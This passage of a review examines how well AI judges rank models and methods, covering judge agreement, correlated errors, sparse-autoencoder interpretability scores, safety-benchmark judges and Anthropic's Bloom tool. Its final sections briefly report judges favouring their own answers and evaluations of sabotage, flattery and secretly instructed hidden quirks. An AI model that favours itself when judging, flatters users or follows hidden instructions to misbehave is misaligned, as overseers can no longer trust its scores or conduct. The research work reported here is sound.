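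### Judges that agree almost perfectly

Other studies find much closer agreement between judges. In *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges marked 23 language models' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian exams for magistrates. Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings at once. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random ones. For the four judges, W was 0.984. The lowest tau between any two judges was 0.897, which means they ordered 13 of the 253 pairs of models differently.

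The wide range in the models' performance explains much of this. Average marks ran from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10, so most pairs were easy to rank. The judges also shared the official marking scheme, whereas Han and Kim's judges had to decide for themselves what makes a good answer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had overall averages only 0.05 points apart, and the judges split two against two on which was better.

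Comparing the judges revealed one likely bias, GPT-5.1's apparent preference for its own answers. GPT-5.1 scored the other four leading models 0.55 to 0.79 points lower than the other judges did on average, but scored its own answers only 0.22 points lower. It was also the only judge to rank GPT-5.1 above Claude 4.5 Opus. This is a single case, though, and could have other causes.

No human graded any of the answers. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that "agreement is not the same as correctness" and that all four judges might reward length or formal language, or miss the same subtle legal errors.

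The six judges that Nagl and colleagues compared on German law exams also ranked the 12 models in much the same order. However, BERTScore, which only measures how similar a text is to the reference solution, correlated at 0.97 with the main judge's ranking on the benchmark's larger set of exams. If a similarity measure can match the judge that well, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they assess legal reasoning.

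The main judge agreed less closely with the human graders on the 15 solutions by language models, which mattered most, than on the full set of 45. All six judges also did worse on those 15 in the alternative annotator test, although the test is very imprecise with so few solutions.

### How shared errors inflate agreement

Suppose two judges each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of the answers they agree on are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, but only 80% of the answers are right. A researcher without labels sees the agreement rates, 68% and 100%, and would probably trust the judges more in the second case.

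With three judges, it is even possible to calculate accuracy from agreement, provided the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. If two judges have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, then

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

The pairwise agreement rates of three judges give three equations for their three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of the questions, each accuracy comes out at 80%, which is correct. If all three judges make the same errors, they always agree, and the equations give an accuracy of 100%.

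Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine language models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it differed from their most common label. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes for *k* judges:

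effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote did no better than the best single judge on this dataset, and it did worse by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two similar ones. But without true labels, a researcher can't know which judge is best. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone, was right on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote.

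Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39 across companies and about 0.44 within them. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average to 0.46.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings of ambiguous items, many of which Kohli included deliberately. At least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But even on those 179 clear items, nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

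The same formula shows how much a panel can reduce judge bias in a ranking. Suppose a judge's bias toward a method is typically 5 points in either direction. Averaging nine judges with independent biases would reduce it to 1.7 points. If the biases have a correlation of 0.39, the average is still off by 3.4 points, and adding more judges can't bring that below 3.1. Kohli measured errors on single items, so the correlation between biases toward whole methods may be higher or lower. In Han and Kim's data, the majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite reached alone.

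### Shared errors or noisy voters

In September 2026, Arena, the company that runs the voting site, published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, an analysis of newer models. Its main finding is that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim, the analysis had 12 models judge 1,460 English contests. When all 12 chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

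The unanimous judges were not necessarily mistaken in the other 39.4%, because each contest has only one person's vote. If that person picks the worse answer, by accident or because of an unusual taste, every competent judge disagrees with the vote.

Han and Kim ran into the same problem. In contests where all three cheap judges chose a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with an expected 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. But when they compared whole models, which averages out the oddities of single votes, all three judges were wrong together on only one of 23 pairs. This suggests that much of the overlap in errors comes from the voters. Measuring the rest would require several votes on the same contest.

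### Outputs with a known order

Researchers can test a judge on outputs whose order they already know, instead of comparing it with other judges. They take a good text, damage it by increasing amounts, and check that the judge's score falls at each step.

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested whether this gives the same verdict on automatic metrics as human labels do:

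1. A language model rewrote reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention.
2. The researchers correlated each metric's scores with the levels of damage.
3. They also correlated each metric's scores with human ratings of real outputs.
4. They checked whether the metrics that did well in step 2 also did well in step 3, using a Spearman correlation across metrics.

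They used three language models to introduce the damage, each with and without worked examples. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations in step 4 across these six versions.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Answering questions in Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Answering questions in English (MOCHA) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Translating Czech into Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
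| Translating English into Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Translating English into Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |

For news summaries, one version gave 0.04 and another 0.83. The high values for Czech–Ukrainian translation are partly an artefact, because the standard ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters, which breaks the metric and makes it easy to rank last. Eigler and colleagues suggest that English–Czech did badly because the translation systems are all good and therefore hard to rank.

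The results have limited relevance to AI judges. None of the metrics was a language model with a judging prompt. The comparison with human judgments used scores for single texts, so it doesn't show whether a metric that passes would rank methods correctly. The researchers also included several settings of each of seven metrics, and different settings of the same metric, such as ten versions of BLEU, are not independent tests. Most importantly, a researcher with a new task can't know whether it will behave like Czech questions or like English–Czech translation. Eigler and colleagues accept that new tasks may still need a small set of human labels.

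### From planted flaws to real differences

A planted flaw is often easier to spot than the differences between real methods, as the AutoMetrics results suggested. Pires and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the official marking scheme and had it write exam answers. All four judges gave these answers nearly full marks, averaging 9.96 out of 10, while the best real model scored 6.97. The judges can therefore recognise an answer that contains everything in the marking scheme, but this is little evidence of whether they can tell a 6.2 from a 6.5.

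A judge can also detect one kind of flaw reliably and still have a strong bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was cut short, and they chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. The same judges had a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly favouring Markdown over plain prose, while their position bias was at most 0.04.

The most serious problem for rankings is that the damaged versions usually all come from the same text. They share an author and much of their style, so a preference for one method's style affects them all about equally. The test therefore measures how well the judge detects errors in one method's outputs. It doesn't show whether the judge's own mistakes differ between methods, which is what leads to wrong rankings.

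A better design is to plant the same kinds of errors in every method's outputs. Suppose researchers take 100 outputs that the judge accepted from each of methods A and B, and introduce one factual error into each output. If the judge then rejects 90 of A's outputs and only 70 of B's, its true negative rate is probably lower for B, and it will accept a larger share of B's mistakes. With 100 outputs per method, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and finding it requires no true labels.

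The researchers can also use planted errors to estimate the smallest difference the judge can detect. They make three copies of one method's outputs, plant errors in 2% of the outputs in the first copy, 5% in the second and 10% in the third, and have the judge rank the copies. If the judge catches 40 of 50 errors planted in 1,000 outputs, a true drop of 5 percentage points appears as a drop of 4.

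Neither test shows whether the judge rejects more of A's correct answers than of B's, or how many mistakes each method makes on its own. Someone has to check real outputs to find that out.

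## Tests of AI judges in interpretability and safety research

Interpretability researchers have no ground truth for what happens inside a neural network. Safety researchers can ask people to label a model's responses, but labelling thousands of them is slow and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Both fields therefore rely on AI judges, but few of their studies compare a judge's ranking of methods with one based on true labels.

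### How a language model scores a feature

A language model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. One number tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the list hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that converts the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original list from it. Training minimises

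‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁

where *x* is the original list, *x̂* is the rebuilt one, *h* is the longer list and *λ* sets how strongly training favours zeros. Each entry of *h* is a *feature*, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or mentions of cake. Autoencoders differ in their training recipe, their number of features and how many features are active at once, and researchers want to know which version is best.

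The usual AI judge for this is *automated interpretability scoring*. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe a standard version that uses GPT-4o-mini:

1. Select 1,000 features that are active at least some of the time, and record their activity on 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text.
2. For each feature, show the language model texts that activate it, with the activating words marked, and have the model write a short description of the feature.
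3. Mix four texts that activate the feature with ten random ones, remove the marks, and ask the model to predict from the description which of the 14 activate it.
4. Score the feature by the share of correct predictions, and average over the features to score the autoencoder.

A computer can look up which texts activate a feature, so no second judge has to grade the predictions. But a feature can score badly because it has no clear meaning or because the language model described it poorly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) raises this problem and proposes scores that skip the description. The true label would be how well a person can understand the feature. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models' judgements correlate with people's on this task, which is item-level evidence.

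The usable part of the scale is also narrow. A model that always predicts "no activation" scores about 0.71, because it is right about the ten random texts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that an autoencoder with random weights still scored 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the properly trained one. Differences between two good autoencoders therefore have to fit into the range above roughly 0.7.

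Scores change considerably when different language models write the descriptions and make the predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a change to training that routes the dominant direction in the activations around the autoencoder. On the language model Pythia-1.4B, this raised the score of the most important features from 0.55 to 0.73 (0.5 is chance) when Qwen wrote the descriptions and Mistral made the predictions. With the roles swapped, the new training still scored higher, but the gain shrank from 0.18 to 0.07 (from 0.67 to 0.74).

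### Measures that use human labels

*Sparse probing* starts from concepts people have already labelled, such as the profession of the person in a biography. Researchers find the feature whose average activity differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it, train a simple classifier on that feature alone, and measure its accuracy on new texts. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks of this kind. Another supervised measure, *spurious correlation removal*, starts with a classifier that has wrongly learned to predict profession from gender. Researchers delete the features most closely linked to gender and measure how much the classifier improves.

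Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 autoencoders, trained with seven recipes, on eight measures. As the autoencoders grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, automated interpretability scores generally rose, while most recipes got worse at spurious correlation removal. Ranking a large and a small autoencoder by these two measures would therefore often give opposite orders. The paper reports trends but no rank correlation between automated interpretability and the supervised measures.

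Chanin's results suggest that the supervised measure, rather than the judge, may be at fault. He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how well each had recovered them. Sparse probing tracked true recovery reasonably well, with Spearman correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the task and the number of features used. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation with true recovery was 0.65 when he deleted ten features, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten, it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 imperfect ones. Karvonen and colleagues deleted 20 features for their main results, so their reference ranking may be poor. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability this way because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

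Chanin tested a real autoencoder after damaging its decoder, the part that rebuilds the activations. The decoder assigns each feature a direction in which to push the activations, and Chanin shuffled these directions among the features. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing hardly changed, while three other measures collapsed. The first two scores depend only on when a feature is active, so they can't distinguish a working decoder from a useless one.

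Karvonen and colleagues found another limitation by training autoencoders on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. These autoencoders scored only slightly lower on automated interpretability than ones trained on the finished model, though sparse probing clearly separated the two groups. The judge's scores could still be correct, because features of an untrained network could respond to particular words, which would make them easy to describe. A high score would then show that a feature is easy to describe, but not that it reveals something the model has learned.

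Chanin also compared how different measures ranked the same autoencoders. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.44 for four deliberately different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for four variants of a single recipe. He trained each variant three times from different random starts, and only seven of the 34 scores he examined, not including automated interpretability, differed reliably between variants. Researchers usually compare small changes to a recipe, so the difficulty of ranking similar autoencoders is a more serious problem than the disagreement over width.

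### Interpretability and steering

Some researchers want readable features because they hope to use them to control a model. In *steering*, they add a feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes, for example to make it write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five recipes and six levels of sparsity. An AI judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the researchers combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean.

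The two rankings had a tau-b of 0.30 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. But 2,700 of the 4,005 pairs compare autoencoders for different language models, which researchers rarely need to do. Within the three language models, tau-b was 0.22, 0.31 and 0.46. When autoencoders were grouped by sparsity, tau-b was highest for the sparsest group (0.54) and slightly negative for the two densest, but those two groups had only 15 autoencoders each, so the negative values could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved a lot and its correlation with interpretability disappeared.

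These results are a good reason not to use interpretability scores to choose an autoencoder for steering. They are weak evidence about the judge's accuracy, because steering is a different quality and an AI judge measured it too. Even if both judges were perfect, their scores might agree only weakly. Steering uses the decoder's directions, which automated interpretability ignores, so Chanin's shuffled autoencoder would keep its interpretability score but be useless for steering.

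### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features of image models directly with human labels. They used two collections of photographs, one of birds that people had labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and one of everyday scenes that people had labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, a program picked the feature, or up to three features, whose activity best matched the labels.

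A feature can match a label for the wrong reason. One feature that seemed to detect sports balls, for example, responded to tennis scenes in general, including one without a visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute or object, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. They had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes after filtering out bad edits.

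They then compared the two scores across four training recipes and six autoencoder sizes. On the birds, autoencoders that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to the edits. On the everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero when up to three features could represent an object, and negative when only one could. The largest autoencoders usually still matched the labels well but responded less reliably to the edits.

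So two measures based on the same human labels can rank autoencoders differently, and a judge that agreed with one would disagree with the other. Klotz and colleagues didn't test a language-model judge, but their labels would give a better reference ranking than another automatic score would. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared only automatic measures of image autoencoders and found that neither of its two interpretability scores correlated strongly with any other measure.

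### CE-Bench, a proxy for a proxy

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, wanted a cheaper score that doesn't need a language model to judge each feature. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, with both stories in a pair about the same subject. An autoencoder scores well if at least one feature responds very differently to the two stories, and at least one responds very differently to their subject than to the average subject. The score subtracts a penalty for having many active features.

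Gulko and colleagues validated this score on 48 autoencoders, using SAEBench's automated interpretability scores as what they call "ground truth". The two rankings ordered 77.3% of pairs the same way, with a Spearman correlation of 0.71. Part of that agreement comes from tuning, because they chose the size of the penalty that gave the best agreement on these same 48 autoencoders. Without the penalty, the figures were 70.1% and 0.55. They would need to test the score on new autoencoders to find out how much of the improvement remains. The improvement also suggests that ranking autoencoders by the number of active features alone might reproduce much of the SAEBench ranking.

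This validation can show that CE-Bench is a usable substitute for the SAEBench score when researchers can tolerate about one reversed pair in four, but it can't show that either score measures interpretability. Suppose SAEBench orders 80% of pairs as people would. A proxy that agrees with SAEBench on 77% of pairs could then agree with people on anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on how often its disagreements with SAEBench correct SAEBench's mistakes. If those disagreements are independent of SAEBench's mistakes, the figure is about 66%.

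### Judges of harmful responses

Most safety benchmarks send harmful requests to a model and report the share of its responses that a judge calls harmful. Studies that compare such judges with people mostly measure agreement on single responses. For example, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed closely with the judge on which were unsafe (kappa = 0.86). But the study compares five models, so an even split would give only 37 labelled responses per model. With 37 responses, a harmful-response rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too large to show a moderate bias toward one model.

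*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found such bias when it compared several safety judges with human labels on the outputs of different models under different attacks. Judges validated on one model's outputs became less accurate on the outputs of other models and defences, which the paper attributes to differences in language. For Llama-3.1-8B, it also found no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and people's ratings. A high kappa on one model's outputs is therefore weak evidence that a judge will agree with people about other models' outputs.

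Studies that look at rankings have mostly compared judges with each other. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded the same 15,822 responses to Bengali prompts. Claude labeled 53.6% of the responses harmful and Gemini labeled 50.0%. Their labels had a kappa of 0.79, and their rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The paper concludes that its findings don't depend on the choice of judge. That is fair for these two judges, but both could make the same mistakes in Bengali.

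In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) changed the judge's instructions instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' responses to 400 harmful requests using 12 differently worded prompts, all based on the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. If a company required a rate below 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass with three of the prompts and fail with nine.

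The order of the models was much more stable than their scores, because a stricter prompt usually raised the harmful-response rates of most models together. The average tau between two prompts was 0.89, or about one reversed pair out of 15. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe with every prompt. Most reversals were between models of similar safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower harmful-response rate than GLM-5 with nine prompts, a higher rate with two, and the same rate with one. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of this pair differed between at least two prompts in 83.6% of the samples.

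In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs. The design can't fully separate the effect of the judge from that of the prompt. Sonnet was also grading itself as well as five competitors. Zhang had no human labels, so he couldn't say which prompt was right, but the study had only about 2,400 responses, few enough for people to label them all.

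The judge's definition of safety can also differ from the researcher's. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 judges responded to new information and to changes in the definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition conflicted with their existing views. For example, a hospital might allow its chatbot to discuss drug overdoses with doctors. A judge that still treats such answers as harmful would rank a chatbot that follows this policy below one that refuses.

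The size of the problem probably depends on the kind of harm. In Zhang's study, changing the prompt changed the harmful-response rate by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests but not at all for harassment, where the judge found no harmful responses with any prompt. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges handled explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe financial advice. It measured only the judges' consistency, without reference labels.

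### Bloom and automated behavioural evaluations

Newer tools automate the whole evaluation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, measures behaviours such as sabotage or flattery. A researcher describes a behaviour, and a language model generates situations that might provoke it, plays the user and simulates any software tools. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The main result for a tested model is the share of its conversations that score at least 7.

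Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations. With only 40 conversations, the confidence interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The conversations also covered 12 behaviours, so part of the correlation may come from some behaviours being more obvious than others. About three conversations per behaviour are too few to show how well the judge measures any one of them.

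In a second test, Gupta and colleagues gave a Claude model secret instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, then compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but the researchers read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences, though the test has the usual weakness of relying on planted flaws.

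In the closest thing to a ranking test, Bloom ranked four Claude models by how much they favour themselves when choosing between options. Its ranking matched Anthropic's earlier evaluation in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, a document published with the model. However, four models are easy to order correctly by luck, and the reference was another evaluation rather than human labels. Opus 4.1 also ran the evaluation, although it was one of the four models tested, and it had access to the identity of each model it tested.

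The models' order by bias wasn't very stable either. Kendall's W was 0.63 across four conversation lengths but only 0.38 across four levels of reasoning effort for the evaluating model, not far above the 0.25 expected from random rankings. Sonnet 4.5 almost always showed the least bias, but the order of the other three varied.

Researchers using Bloom have to check the conversations as well as the judge. Each conversation adapts to the tested model's replies, so the models don't face the same items, and the choice of model to play the user matters a lot. In a test of a quirk that makes a model more and more cheerful, the scores of the quirky and normal versions differed by about 6 points out of 10 with most of the models that played the user. With GPT-5 playing the user, they differed by only 1 point, although the judge was the same. A judge could score every conversation perfectly and still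 produce a misleading ranking if the conversations gave one model fewer chances to misbehave.

### What each study tested

None of these results compare methods that developers optimised against the judge with methods they didn't, so the effect of circularity in these fields is largely unmeasured. The table covers the other three tests.

| Study | Single outputs | Overall ranking | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
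| Karvonen and colleagues | Cited earlier human comparison | Trends against supervised measures, no coefficient | No |
| Chanin | No | 0.44 between different measures | 0.08 between different measures |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Tau-b 0.30 with AI-judged steering | No |
| Klotz and colleagues | No AI judge | Two human-label measures agreed on birds, not on everyday scenes | No |
| Gulko and colleagues | No | Spearman 0.71 with an AI-judged score | No |
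| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | Kappa 0.86 with one person | No | No |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Accuracy against human labels fell on new models | No | No |
| *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* | Kappa 0.79 between two judges | Spearman 0.98 between two judges | No |
| Zhang | Kappa 0.62 between prompts | Tau 0.89 between prompts | Frequent reversals between prompts |
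| Gupta and colleagues | Spearman 0.86 with human labels | Same order of four models as another evaluation | No |
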